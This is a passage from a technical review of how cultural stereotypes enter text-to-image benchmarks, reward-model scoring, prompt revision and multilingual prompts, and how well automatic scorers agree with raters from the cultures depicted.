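A prompt set can contain stereotypes before anyone generates a picture. The Cultural Atlas explains other cultures to Australians, so its writers have more reason to describe unfamiliar customs than shared ones. An Australian might need an explanation of touching an elder's feet, but not of an Indian family watching television after dinner. Even if each statement is accurate, the collection can make India look more exotic than it is. Travel websites probably have a similar bias, because they list places that visitors want to see.

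Turning text into pictures can strengthen the effect. According to the Atlas, most Iranians believe in Islam, many younger people have withdrawn because of its politicisation, and the devout often practise privately at home. GPT-4o turned this into two prompts, one for an Iranian family praying at home and one for an elderly man praying in a quiet mosque. The man's age may reflect the point about young people, but both prompts show prayer. It's hard to show somebody not practising a religion, so requiring every prompt to be drawable discards much of the passage's content.

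C3 relied on GPT-4's depiction of China. The five starting captions include a dragon dance at the opening of a "Chinese restaurant", a feast on a "Chinese-style bamboo mat" and a woman in a qipao, a close-fitting traditional dress. These captions describe China from an outsider's perspective, since most people there would just call the place a restaurant, and later captions build on them. GPT-4's instructions included a warning about stereotypes, but only as a mistake that image generators make.

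Bhalerao and colleagues include prompts that explicitly ask for stereotypical clothing. One of their simple prompts describes a Vietnamese girl "wearing traditional attire" in front of the Golden Gate Bridge. The more detailed version, from MosAIG, puts her in an áo dài, a long Vietnamese tunic. A real twelve-year-old on holiday in San Francisco would more likely wear jeans, but a generator that draws jeans scores lower because the prompt asks for traditional dress. This set therefore can't show whether reward tuning makes generators add traditional dress when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

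### Stereotypes in the reference answers

Some prompt sets also need a standard for judging the pictures. For each activity, Malakouti and colleagues had several language models list the expected clothes, objects, actions, background and spatial arrangement, then removed duplicates and errors in a separate step. They give the Eiffel Tower as an example of a background detail. If it were on the list for eating at home in France, a picture of an ordinary kitchen in Lyon would lose a point for leaving it out.

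They try to offset this with an exaggeration score, which penalises pictures that contain more stereotyped details than real photographs do. A language model lists stereotypes for the country, and an automatic scorer measures how strongly each one appears in a picture:

exaggeration = largest value, over all listed stereotypes, of max(0, score of the picture − average score of the photographs)

A generated picture's exaggeration is the largest gap between a stereotype's score for that picture and the same stereotype's average score for real photographs. This is averaged over the generated pictures for each activity. Suppose "conical hat" scores 0.30 for a generated picture and averages 0.20 for real photographs. If no other stereotype has a bigger gap, the exaggeration is 0.10. But if the photographs also show too many hats and average 0.28, the exaggeration falls to 0.02.

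The researchers collected 20 photographs from Google for each activity, half with an English search and half with a translated one, and kept the five with the highest CLIP scores. They also found that scores of this type rise as pictures become more exaggerated. The five photographs may therefore be among the most stereotyped of the 20, which would make generated pictures look less exaggerated than they are.

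### Festivals and national labels

Dates of significance account for 34% of the *CulturalFrames* prompts, etiquette for 24%, religion and family for 14% each, and greetings for 13%. The researchers attribute the large share for dates to the amount of text about them in the Cultural Atlas. Festive prompts probably make up more than 34% of the set, since even the assertion about greeting elders led to a prompt about a harvest festival.

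A prompt set with too many festivals can hide the stereotypes it is meant to find. A family in áo dài is plausible at Tết, the Vietnamese New Year, but odd at an ordinary weekday breakfast. If tuning made a generator draw national costume for every prompt about Vietnam, its festival pictures might look as good as before or better, and only prompts about ordinary days would expose the change. A set meant to measure stereotyping therefore needs plenty of everyday prompts, and researchers should report results on them separately from results on festival prompts.

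Naming a country in a prompt can also create a demand for visible national markers. *CulturalFrames* requires every prompt to make the country recognisable, usually with words such as "Iranian" or "Polish". Raters often marked these words as badly depicted, sometimes because a country-specific element was missing. One rejected the people in a picture of a Brazilian family's Good Friday meal because they looked "more like Asian people", although Brazil has the largest population of Japanese descent outside Japan. A generator could satisfy such a rater by making everyone look the way foreigners expect Brazilians to look.

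Removing the country name would not solve this, since the generator would then probably draw its American default. It is more informative to use several versions of one prompt:

- "a family having breakfast"
- "a family having breakfast in Vietnam"
- "a family having breakfast in Hanoi"
- "a Vietnamese family having breakfast in California"

If conical hats appear only in the second version, the country name triggers them. If they also appear in the California scene, the generator associates them with Vietnamese people wherever they live. Giving the four prompts to a base model and its tuned version would show whether tuning strengthens either association. The sets in the table have parts of this design, such as the country-free prompts in *Exposing Blindspots* and the mixed scenes in the set by Bhalerao and colleagues. None appears to combine these parts for everyday scenes.

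### Prompts that a safety filter removes

A prompt can pass every check and still produce no picture. Imagen 3 blocked 290 of the 983 *CulturalFrames* prompts, mainly because of rules against depicting children. OpenAI's GPT-Image blocked five, and the two open models blocked none. For *CuRe*, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 produced only 33.5% of the requested pictures of named public figures, such as actors, politicians and athletes, compared with between 78.5% and 97.6% for the other five subjects.

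These losses affect some topics more than others. A filter against pictures of children removes many prompts about families, possibly including the one about grandchildren touching their grandfather's feet. To compare all four generators fairly, *CulturalFrames* used only prompts for which every generator had produced a picture, which leaves at most 693. One company's filter therefore changes the test for all the others, and the comparison includes fewer prompts about family life.

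Imagen 3 averaged 0.79 out of 1 for how well its pictures matched the prompts. Counting the 290 blocked prompts as zero would lower the average to about 0.56. That figure is closer to what a user would experience, but it no longer measures how well the model draws other cultures. Researchers studying reward tuning can avoid this problem by using open generators without a filter. Otherwise, they should report how many prompts each model blocked for each country and subject.

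### Checking whether the prompts are out of distribution

A prompt about another culture may still be in distribution for a reward model. "Japanese temple in autumn" could be close to hundreds of prompts that users wrote for fantasy landscapes, while a prompt for an ordinary American breakfast might be close to very few. Evaluators should check that prompts are unfamiliar to the model before blaming a wrong score on unfamiliarity.

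One way is to measure each test prompt's distance from the reward model's training prompts. A text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, e, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance is then

distance(p) = 1 − max over training prompts t of cos(e(p), e(t))

where cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A distance of 0.2 means little by itself, so the researcher also calculates distances for prompts from the same preference dataset that the reward model did not train on. A test prompt could count as out of distribution if it is farther away than 95% of these. With Pick-a-Pic, it would be best to hold out all of a user's prompts together. People often try small variations of one prompt, and if some variations stay in the training data, the held-out ones will look artificially close.

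A prompt's distance from the training data also depends on its style. Many DiffusionDB prompts are strings of artists' names and quality words, so a plain sentence may be far from them whatever country it mentions. A control that changes only the place, such as "a family having breakfast in Ohio", can separate the two effects. If the Ohio and Vietnam prompts are equally far from the training data, the distance is due to the style or the subject of breakfast rather than the mention of Vietnam.

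Sentence distance can also be small when two prompts differ in an important word. The encoder may place "a family having breakfast in Italy" very close to the same prompt about Vietnam because five of the six words match, even if no training prompt mentions Vietnam. The researcher should also count how many training prompts name the country, its cities and its dishes, including spelling variants such as "pho" and "phở". Someone then has to read the matches, since a search for "china" will also return prompts about porcelain, and one for "turkey" will return prompts about Thanksgiving dinners.

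*CuRe* includes a count of this kind, but for pretraining data. Its researchers searched the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the names of all 300 items. Many names, particularly those of buildings and works of art, were very rare. The count helps explain why that generator might depict an item poorly, but it doesn't show how a reward model would score a picture of the item.

Liu and colleagues compared C3, their set of Chinese captions, with 500 captions from COCO, which supplied about a quarter of HPDv2's training prompts. Raters gave at least 3 out of 5 to 78% of the pictures Stable Diffusion made from COCO captions, but to only 57% of those it made from C3 captions. C3 is harder for the generator, but the Chinese content may not be the main reason. C3 captions average 29 words and nearly 11 objects, compared with 10 words and fewer than four objects in COCO. A fair test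 would compare C3 with equally long captions about familiar subjects.

*CulturalFrames* comes closest to addressing the question about reward models. It suggests that HPSv2 performed poorly on the paper's prompts because the model's preference data lacked variety in both prompts and raters. That may be true, but the paper does not measure how far its prompts were from that data. None of the nine sets in the table appears to include this measurement for any reward model.

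The check would have to be repeated for each reward model, because a prompt far from one dataset may be close to another. *HPSv3++*, for example, uses a new dataset with 185,000 prompts balanced across more than 20 kinds of scene. The prompts used to tune the generator need a separate check, since they may come from another source. A large distance shows only that a prompt is unfamiliar, but the reward model may still score pictures made from it correctly, perhaps because the network it started from had already learned what phở looks like.

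## What changes when the same prompt is written in another language

"Một gia đình đang ăn sáng" is Vietnamese for "a family having breakfast". The prompt doesn't mention a country, but many people who type it live in Vietnam and expect a breakfast they would recognise. A generator can disappoint them by reacting to the language with conical hats and rice terraces, or by ignoring the language and drawing the same pancakes as for the English prompt.

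The surface form of a prompt is its language and script, as distinct from its meaning. It can affect the result at four steps:

1. Many commercial systems first pass the prompt to a language model, which may translate it, expand it or both.
2. A text encoder turns the text into lists of numbers. An encoder trained mostly on English may split a Vietnamese word into fragments that it rarely saw in training.
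3. The generator draws a picture from those numbers. Its training captions may have linked Vietnamese text with particular kinds of picture.
4. During tuning or evaluation, a reward model reads the prompt with its own text encoder and scores the picture. Depending on the set-up, it may read the Vietnamese original, an English translation or the expanded prompt.

Developers usually tune only the generator and leave both text encoders unchanged. Reward tuning therefore can't improve how an encoder processes Vietnamese, but it can change what the generator draws when the encoder's output is vague.

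### What commercial systems add to a prompt

Prompt revision is the automatic rewriting of a user's prompt before the system generates an image. Users usually can't switch it off and often can't see the revised prompt. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied three commercial systems that return the revised text to software developers: DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room". They then made 31 more versions of each, pairing a place with a language used there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. This gave 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

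DALL-E 3 revised some prompts drastically. Its revision of "an opposition politician in Australia" put the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala in a eucalyptus tree in front. Its revision of an Arabic prompt about a person doing sports in Egypt described a runner on the banks of the Nile with the pyramids in the background.

To compare places, the researchers measured how far each revised prompt moved from the revised version of the same prompt with no place:

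markedness = 1 − cos(revised prompt without a place, revised prompt with a place)

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. Prompts about the United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. Finnish prompts about Finland had the highest, up to 0.47. A prompt about Finland ought to differ from one that names no place, so a high value isn't a fault in itself. The comparison also changes both the country and the language, because the prompts about the United States stayed in English.

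For the most affected places, mainly Switzerland and the Nordic countries, 77% to 96% of the revised prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive added words, whatever the prompt's subject. For example, snow and pine trees appeared in Finnish prompts about advertising, politics and family life.

Urman and colleagues tested whether such words change the pictures by giving original prompts and GPT-Image's revisions of them to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, two open generators with no revision step. The prompts were in English and were about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A vision-language model then described every picture. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that contain a given word.

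| Place | Word | FLUX.2-dev, original | FLUX.2-dev, revised | SDXL Lightning, original | SDXL Lightning, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | union (as in Union Jack) | 11.7 | 40.1 | 2.2 | 18.2 |
| United Kingdom | decker (as in double-decker) | 5.5 | 16.1 | 1.1 | 12.8 |
| Australia | desert | 0.0 | 14.3 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| Australia | arid | 2.6 | 13.6 | 2.2 | 11.4 |

The same generator drew both pictures with the same settings, so the revised text must have caused these increases. India was a partial exception because the generators already drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts, though revision added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The published scores for how narrow the vocabulary became are less reliable than these counts. Each score is an average of two fractions, so it can't exceed 1, yet the score for the United Kingdom is 1.29.

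A smaller test on Switzerland separated the effect of revising a prompt from the effect of changing its language. The researchers compared unrevised prompts in German, French or Italian with unrevised English prompts that ended "in Switzerland", and then with revised versions of those English prompts. Revision introduced lederhosen and fondue, while changing only the language introduced words with no obvious link to Switzerland, such as "billboard" and "stovetop". Some of these words may come from pictures where the generator misinterpreted the prompt, since the researchers didn't remove such cases.

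### Why revision can look like reward tuning

Suppose a company releases a reward-tuned generator together with a new step that revises prompts, and nearly all its pictures of Cairo now contain pyramids. Someone who compares the new product with the old one may blame the tuning, even though the revision step added "pyramids" to the prompt.

The preference score could rise for the same reason. GPT-Image revised a Finnish prompt about a lawyer to include clean lighting and high detail, along with snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag. The lighting and detail probably raise the picture's score from a reward model, while the buildings and flag make it more stereotyped. The result would resemble the effect of tuning that trades cultural accuracy for a higher score, even though no weights have changed.

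Prompt revision can also hide an effect of tuning. When the prompt was just "a family", DALL-E 3 revised it to describe an East Asian mother, a White father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children. If tuning had made the generator draw White families by default, the revised prompt would hide that default.

The two effects can combine when a developer tunes a generator on revised prompts and the reward model scores images against the same prompts. If the reviser has added pyramids to a prompt about Cairo, a picture without them loses points for failing to match. Tuning could then build the reviser's stereotype into the generator's weights. An experiment on reward tuning therefore has to hold constant the exact text that reaches the generator.

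### Whether a picture follows the meaning or the language

The surface form of a prompt also affects the output of generators without a revision step. *SoS* (Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) reviews three earlier findings. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), Struppek and colleagues found that replacing a single letter in a prompt with a lookalike from another script could bring in cultural elements tied to that script. In *Navigating Cultural Chasms*, Ventura and colleagues translated parts of prompts about cultural concepts into ten languages and found that the language affected the cultural associations in the pictures. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes and Prompt Engineering May Not Help You* (2024), Friedrich and colleagues showed that prompting in several languages can amplify gender stereotypes.

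Holtermann and colleagues wanted to measure the conflict between meaning and language directly. They combined 171 cultural identities, such as "German", with the words "person", "woman" and "man" in three short templates. This gave 1,539 English prompts, which native speakers translated into 13 other languages. Each of seven generators produced one picture per prompt in every language, about 151,000 in all.

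A prompt in Finnish for "a photo of a German person" can pull the picture towards Germany through its meaning or towards Finland through its language. The researchers' surface-over-semantics score compares the two:

score = cos(meaning reference, image) − cos(language reference, image)

All three terms are image embeddings. The meaning reference is the average embedding of all pictures from prompts about German people, in any language and from any generator. The language reference is the average for all pictures from Finnish prompts, whichever identity they name. A picture of a man in a snowy forest might have a similarity of 0.62 to the German reference and 0.70 to the Finnish one. Its score would be 0.62 − 0.70 = −0.08, so the language had more influence. A picture of the same man on a Berlin street might have similarities of 0.71 and 0.60, for a score of 0.11.

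The score never compares a picture with text, so a scorer that handles Finnish poorly can't distort it. But zero isn't a reliable neutral point, because the score also depends on how varied the two groups of pictures are. The average of a varied group is far from most of its members. Comparing scores between generators or languages is therefore safer than relying on the sign of a single score.

### How well the score agrees with people

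For each of 450 pictures, three annotators with German, Indian and Chinese backgrounds chose the best-fitting culture from five options: the one named in the prompt, one that matched the prompt's language, and three picked at random. The score agreed with the majority label 74.0% of the time, and CLIPScore, which compares a picture with written descriptions, agreed 78.2% of the time.

Most of the score's errors were on pictures from English prompts. It was right for only 51% of these, against 86% for CLIPScore, perhaps because English prompts produce more varied pictures. With English excluded, the score matched people's judgments 79.1% of the time, and CLIPScore matched them 76.3% of the time. When the score attributed a picture to the prompt's language, it was right 94.8% of the time.

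This validation is limited as a check for stereotypes because most of the pictures showed cultures the annotators knew only from outside. They could recognise a place mainly by its best-known features, so they would have more reason to choose "Finnish" for a snowy forest than for an ordinary Finnish kitchen. The score therefore agrees fairly well with what outsiders recognise, which is different from what a Finn would accept.

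### Which generators follow the language

AltDiffusion, a generator with a multilingual text encoder, had the highest average score, 0.05. The other six averages were negative, from −0.007 for Kandinsky 3 to −0.048 for SDXL. AltDiffusion's images shifted towards the prompt's language mainly in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, none of which its training covered. FLUX.1-dev's images shifted most in Korean, Finnish, Japanese and Chinese.

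Holtermann and colleagues report that every generator except AltDiffusion had a "strong" surface tendency in at least two languages. They call a tendency strong if its median score is in the lowest quarter of all combinations of generator and language. About a quarter of the combinations must meet that definition even if all the effects are small, so the finding shows that the strongest effects are spread over six generators, but not how strong they are.

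To locate the effect, the researchers took the prompt's representation from every fourth layer of the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3, and had the generator draw a picture from it. In both models, scores were mostly close to zero in the early layers and became more negative later. That alone is weak evidence, because early layers often produce something like random noise, which is about equally similar to both references. The results from layer 20 onwards in Kandinsky 3 are more informative, because scores for European languages moved back towards zero while scores for most Asian languages became more negative.

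This suggests that much of the effect arises when the encoder processes the text, before any reward is involved. The study didn't test whether reward tuning changes the effect.

### What the language adds to the picture

To see what each language added to the pictures, the researchers had a vision-language model describe them and looked for words that were unusually common for one language. One Stable Diffusion model drew trees in more than 68% of the pictures from Finnish prompts, though the prompts named people from all over the world. Descriptions of more than 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from Amharic prompts contained terms such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush". Even AltDiffusion put sarees in over 16% of its pictures from Hindi prompts.

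The researchers also checked these words against an existing list of stereotypes. FLUX.1-dev's pictures from Chinese prompts covered 61.9% of the listed stereotypes about Chinese people, while none of its pictures from Finnish prompts matched the Finnish list. These percentages are hard to interpret because the Chinese list includes "red", "bright", "clear", "girl" and "left", which could describe many harmless pictures, and the Finnish list has only one entry, "sauna". The individual words are better evidence of stereotyping than the percentages.

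The researchers repeated the test with houses instead of people, in seven languages. The scores correlated at 0.88 with those for people, so the effect isn't limited to faces and clothes, though neither test covered food.

### Generators that read more languages

A multilingual encoder helps a generator follow a prompt's meaning but doesn't guarantee that it will. Kandinsky 2.1 uses an encoder from the same multilingual family as AltDiffusion's, yet its average score was −0.043.

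In *PaMuk-Bench*, Gheorghe, Popa and colleagues (2026) measured how much further training can help. They translated 10,200 English prompts into Arabic, Danish, French, Hindi, Italian and Romanian, then tested four generators before and after training them on part of the set. This was ordinary training on pictures, not reward tuning. The table gives average HPSv2.1 scores.

| Generator | English prompts | Other languages, before training | Other languages, after training |
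|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 26.00 | 16.98 | 20.77 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 28.12 | 19.47 | 24.02 |
| Scale-RAE | 26.84 | 19.50 | 26.23 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 29.67 | 21.13 | 28.07 |

The main text doesn't specify whether the scorers were given the English prompts or the translations. They were probably given the English prompts, because after training, Scale-RAE's scores varied across the six languages by a standard deviation of only 0.22, and a scorer trained on English would be unlikely to score Arabic, Hindi and French prompts so evenly. If so, the gap before training reflects worse images rather than scoring errors caused by the translations.

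Closing this gap can still make pictures from prompts in different languages more alike. The training pictures are tied to the English prompts, so a Hindi prompt for a family breakfast comes with the same picture as the English one. The generator learns what the Hindi words mean, but it also learns to draw the scene it draws by default for the English prompt.

Some recent systems already behave much like this. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, tested six of them on 960 social situations, such as a family setting the rules for its home. Language models judged which values each picture expressed, for example hierarchy or equality between parents and children. On 20 pictures, their judgements matched the majority of human reviewers in 80% to 83% of cases. For each pair of opposing values, A and B, the score was

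(A only − B only) / (A only + B only + both)

where each term counts pictures and the result runs from −1 to 1. Switching from English to Chinese moved no score by more than 0.09 on average across the systems, and it never reversed the preferred value. Asking for a scene in China instead of the United States had a larger effect, raising the score for hierarchy by 0.31 in English prompts. English prompts with no country gave results closer to those for the United States than to those for China.

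The two studies measured different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict the strong language effects in the older generators. For example, a saree can appear in a picture without changing who has authority in it. Lyu and colleagues also ran systems with their prompt-revision steps where available, and a reviser that translates the prompt would remove much of the language's influence before the prompt reaches the encoder. They report Hindi and Thai results only for three commercial systems, because the open generators performed poorly in those languages.

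Comprehension is also uneven across languages with plenty of training data. *WeGenBench* (2026) reports that every model it tested scored lower on Chinese prompts than on English ones, by 0.4 to 5.0 points on average. It warns that the limits of the judging models may affect such scores.

### Reward scores on text the scorer can't read

PickScore and HPS were built from CLIP and use its text encoder to process the prompt. If that encoder doesn't capture the meaning of a Vietnamese prompt, it still outputs an embedding, the reward model still computes a score, and the researcher can't tell from the score that the meaning was lost.

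The reward score for a translated prompt may reflect qualities that suit almost any prompt, such as sharpness, or a link between the language and the country. Web pictures with Vietnamese captions often show Vietnam, so an encoder could learn to associate Vietnamese spelling with rice terraces without learning the word for breakfast. Tuning on a reward based on that encoder would push the generator towards stereotyped images of Vietnam.

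For tuning, the differences in score among pictures made from the same prompt matter more than a lower average score in one language. GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier, subtracts the average reward for each prompt's group of pictures, so a constant penalty for Vietnamese would disappear. Suppose four pictures score 2.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.8 for the English prompt, but 0.51, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.50 for the Vietnamese one. The Vietnamese scores barely distinguish the pictures. But GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which leaves the best and worst pictures 2.7 units apart in English and 2.8 in Vietnamese. The generator then learns as strongly from a meaningless difference of 0.02 as from a real difference of 1.2.

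Average scores matter when comparing languages, but they can mislead in either direction. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) tested reward models and language-model judges on parallel texts in 23 languages and found that languages with fewer resources tended to get higher scores. The study covered text, so it doesn't predict which languages would score higher for images, but it shows why average scores can't be used as a measure of quality.

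The results of Bhalerao and colleagues show how hard it can be to tell whether a low score reflects a bad image or a scorer that handles the prompt's language poorly. They used a version of AltDiffusion that supports Hindi and Vietnamese. CLIPScore averaged 0.31 for English captions and 0.14 for Hindi ones, while Vietnamese captions scored around 0.3. Yet the researchers saw more drawing errors and cultural mistakes with both Hindi and Vietnamese than with English. They don't state in their main text which language the captions were in when they computed CLIPScore. If they used an English CLIP encoder on the Hindi captions, even perfect images could have scored badly.

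The same doubt applies to their fairness measure, which is how much the score changes when the caption describes a different person, such as a girl instead of a boy. Scores changed less for non-English captions (0.17) than for English ones (0.31), which the researchers interpret as more consistent treatment. But a scorer that couldn't read the words for "boy" and "girl" might produce the same result. This scorer could probably read some of the text, because scores also fell when the researchers swapped one landmark's name for another.

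A researcher can test a scorer before using it by checking that pictures usually score higher with their own Vietnamese prompts than with other Vietnamese prompts. If they don't, the scores don't reflect the meaning of the text. Harder pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "breakfast" and "dinner", show how much detail the scorer can detect.

An image-only score can also help explain a drop in ImageReward. *EMoE* (2025) used both scores to compare English and Finnish prompts. If the image-only score stays the same while ImageReward falls, the pictures are probably just as attractive, but either the generator misinterpreted the prompt or ImageReward failed to process it.

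### What an English translation fixes and hides

The simplest remedy is to give the generator the Vietnamese prompt and the reward model an English translation. The reward model can then process the request, and it compares images with the same text whatever the prompt's language. If the generator draws a dragon instead of a breakfast, the score should fall.

When a Vietnamese prompt is translated into English for the reward model, the model no longer has any sign that the user wrote in Vietnamese. It receives only "a family having breakfast", and if it scores pancakes above noodle soup for that sentence, it will do so for users in both Hanoi and Chicago. Tuning on these scores could make the generator follow Vietnamese prompts better but stop drawing Vietnamese breakfasts. An evaluation that uses the same English text would record only the improvement.

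Adding "in Vietnam" to the translation gives the scorer the missing hint, but it changes the request, because the user may be a Vietnamese speaker in California. Researchers can report scores for translations with and without that phrase, since neither conveys exactly what the Vietnamese sentence implies.

A multilingual scorer avoids the translation step. *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) found that a multilingual CLIP model could compete with English-centred ones at matching human rankings of English captions. However, a developer who wanted to use that model's text encoder in PickScore would have to train the encoder further, because PickScore's preference training used a different one.

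That training can bring back the English default. AltDiffusion's encoder, for example, learned partly by imitating an English one. A reward model trained this way would give the Vietnamese prompt nearly the same numbers as its English translation, and so nearly the same preference for pancakes. To learn a different preference, it would need choices made by people who use Vietnamese prompts.

### Checking the translations

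An experiment on language needs translations that change the surface form and nothing else. Researchers have used several methods to get them:

| Study | How the researchers made the translations | What they told translators or reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Holtermann and colleagues | One native speaker per language corrected machine translations | Keep "person", "woman" and "man" distinct, and rephrase unnatural wording |
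| Urman and colleagues | Native speakers checked Google Translate | Preserve the meaning |
| Lyu and colleagues | Translation followed a written rubric | Keep the details and deliberate omissions, and don't adapt the scene to the culture |
| Gheorghe and colleagues | Software voted on some prompts, and people reviewed the rest | Stay faithful to the English, even at the expense of natural wording |

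Gheorghe and colleagues translated each prompt with three systems, from both English and Romanian, and took a vote among the six results. If at least three were identical, the researchers accepted that translation without human review. This happened for about 29% of the prompts in French and Italian but only 9% in Hindi.

Three translation systems can agree and still all be wrong. Spanish, for example, usually requires a choice between *médico* and *médica* for "doctor". All three systems may choose the masculine form, and the generator will then draw a man because the prompt specifies one. Translating back into English doesn't reveal the change, since *el médico* becomes "the doctor" again. A researcher who sees more male doctors in Spanish could mistake the effect of a translation choice for a bias in the generator or the reward.

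Overall similarity scores may also miss a change of gender. Three Romanian reviewers produced identical wording for only 42% of 100 shared prompts on average, yet their versions had an average similarity of 0.987 on one standard measure. Most of the differences were probably harmless, but a single changed ending can change the person described from a woman to a man without lowering such a score much. It is safer to mark every noun that forces a choice of gender and test both forms, plus a neutral form if the language has a natural one.

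Some words have no exact equivalent. Hindi normally distinguishes a father's father, *dādā*, from a mother's father, *nānā*, so a translator has to specify which "grandfather" is meant. Translating the Persian *sofreh*, a cloth spread for a meal, as "cloth" omits the meal. Gheorghe and colleagues let reviewers add a short phrase where one word in the target language covered several English ones, such as the Romanian verb *stă*, which can describe somebody standing or lying down.

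Two translators working independently would expose many of these choices, because each difference between their versions marks a decision the English prompt left open. A third native speaker who hasn't seen the English can then describe the scene each version brings to mind. If one version suggests a formal meal and the other a quick bite before work, the wording may explain a difference between the pictures. Prompts first written in Vietnamese and translated into English need the same check, and they can include ordinary requests that nobody starting from English would think to write.

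## How well automatic scores agree with raters from the culture depicted

Reward tuning replaces human judges with an automatic score, so that score should rank pictures of a culture roughly as people from that culture would. Four of the benchmarks described earlier compare automatic scores with the judgements of raters from the culture depicted. All four used pictures from finished generators, so they test scorers only on ordinary pictures. A scorer can agree with raters on those and still fail on pictures that tuning has pushed towards a high score.

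### Finding people who know the culture

The researchers behind *CulturalFrames* recruited raters on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Raters had to be nationals of the country, born there and still living there, and to have spent most of their first 18 years there. The researchers relaxed the residence rule for China to get enough raters. Between 25 and 83 people rated the pictures for each country, 390 in all. The other three studies used fewer people or looser criteria:

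| Study | Raters | Requirements | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CulturalFrames* | 390 people, three per picture | Birth, nationality, upbringing, residence | Match with the prompt, stereotypes, quality, overall score |
| Bayramli and colleagues | 30 people, three per country | Residence, nationality and birthplace on Prolific, or contact through college communities | Similarity to photographs, match with the description, realism |
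| *CuRe* | Three people per item for each generator | Nationality, plus a question about whether they identify with the culture | Similarity to photographs, whether the item looks typical of the country, offensiveness, stereotypes |
| *Exposing Blindspots* | 17 people, two or three per country | Residence or long experience of the country, and its language | Quality, match with the prompt, cultural representation, best and worst picture |

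People who take online surveys are not a random sample of their country. The average age of the *CulturalFrames* raters was between 31 and 38 in nine of the ten countries, and 44 in Japan. Matching raters by country also does not account for the regional and ethnic differences described earlier, and the residence rule excludes emigrants.

### What the raters had to decide

In *CulturalFrames*, each rater first scored how well the picture matched the prompt, giving 1 for a good match, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a poor one. Raters who gave less than 1 had to say whether the problem was in explicit elements, implicit elements or both, and explain it in writing. In the instructions' example prompt, "People offering flowers to Saraswati statue", the explicit elements are the people, the flowers and the statue. The implicit ones are a temple or home altar, suitable clothes and the goddess's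 usual attributes, such as the veena, a stringed instrument.

The rater then marked yes or no for whether the picture showed a stereotype of their culture, scored its visual quality from 0 to 1, and gave an overall score from 1 to 5. Three raters judged each of 3,637 pictures, for a total of 10,911 ratings.

Raters gave the match between picture and prompt less than full marks in 44% of ratings. Of these lower ratings, 50.3% cited only explicit elements, 31.2% only implicit ones and 17.9% both. Including those that cited both, 68% involved explicit elements and 49% involved implicit ones, or about 30% and 22% of all ratings. These percentages are shares of ratings, not of the elements the prompts asked for.

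The distinction between the two kinds of fault is also unclear. When a rater marks the word "Iranian" because a local detail is missing, the fault can count as explicit even though only someone who knows the country would notice it. The same is true of a Polish rater's complaint that the dumplings in one picture were not pierogi.

About two-thirds of comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil concerned explicit elements, compared with about half from India, China and South Africa and a third from Japan and Iran. A scorer that checks only whether the picture shows what the prompt names would therefore miss more of the objections from Japanese and Iranian raters than from the others.

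Raters flagged 10% to 16% of each generator's pictures as stereotyped, most often for Japan and Iran. Comparisons between countries are uncertain because each country had its own raters. Raters in Asian countries tended to give lower scores on several criteria, including visual quality, perhaps because they saw worse pictures or marked more strictly.

### Comparing scores with ratings

*CulturalFrames* measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the pictures in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. UnifiedReward and VIEScore agreed most closely with the raters. UnifiedReward is a reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, and trained on a broad mix of human preferences and ratings. VIEScore prompts GPT-4o for a score and a written reason.

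| Compared with human ratings | Match with the prompt | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Another human rater | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| VIEScore | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before preference training | 0.17 | 0.14 |

HPSv2, CLIPScore and VQAScore did worse than UnifiedReward and VIEScore on both measures. HPSv2 did relatively well on visual quality, but even the best scorers' results correlated only weakly with people's ratings of it, with a correlation of 0.17 for UnifiedReward.

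The gap between 0.31 and 0.38 looks small, but 0.38 is not the highest correlation a scorer could reach. Suppose each rating is an opinion that the raters share plus an independent personal error. If two raters correlate at ρ, a scorer that captured the shared opinion perfectly would reach

- √ρ against a single rater
- √(3ρ / (1 + 2ρ)) against the average of three raters

With ρ at 0.38, these limits are about 0.62 and 0.80. UnifiedReward's correlation of 0.31 is half the first limit and less than two-fifths of the second. The published description doesn't make clear which comparison the researchers used, and the formulas are only approximate for rank correlations. With either comparison, the scorer has more room for improvement than the table suggests.

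### Ranking all the pictures or only those for one prompt

These correlations pool pictures from different prompts, which makes them an unfair test of reward models trained only on pairs, because such training doesn't determine how scores compare across prompts. HPSv2 could rank the pictures for every prompt correctly and still have a low pooled correlation.

Suppose two pictures of a Vietnamese breakfast get reward scores of 1.1 and 0.9, and the raters give them 5 and 3. Two pictures of a French breakfast get reward scores of 1.8 and 1.6, and the raters give them 4 and 2. Within each pair, the picture with the higher reward score also has the higher rating, but across all four pictures the rank correlation between scores and ratings is 0.

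Pooling can also make a scorer look better than it is. On average, raters gave GPT-Image 0.85 for matching the prompt and FLUX 0.63. A scorer that gave higher scores to GPT-Image's generally cleaner pictures would partly agree with the raters, even if it measured nothing specific to Iran or Poland.

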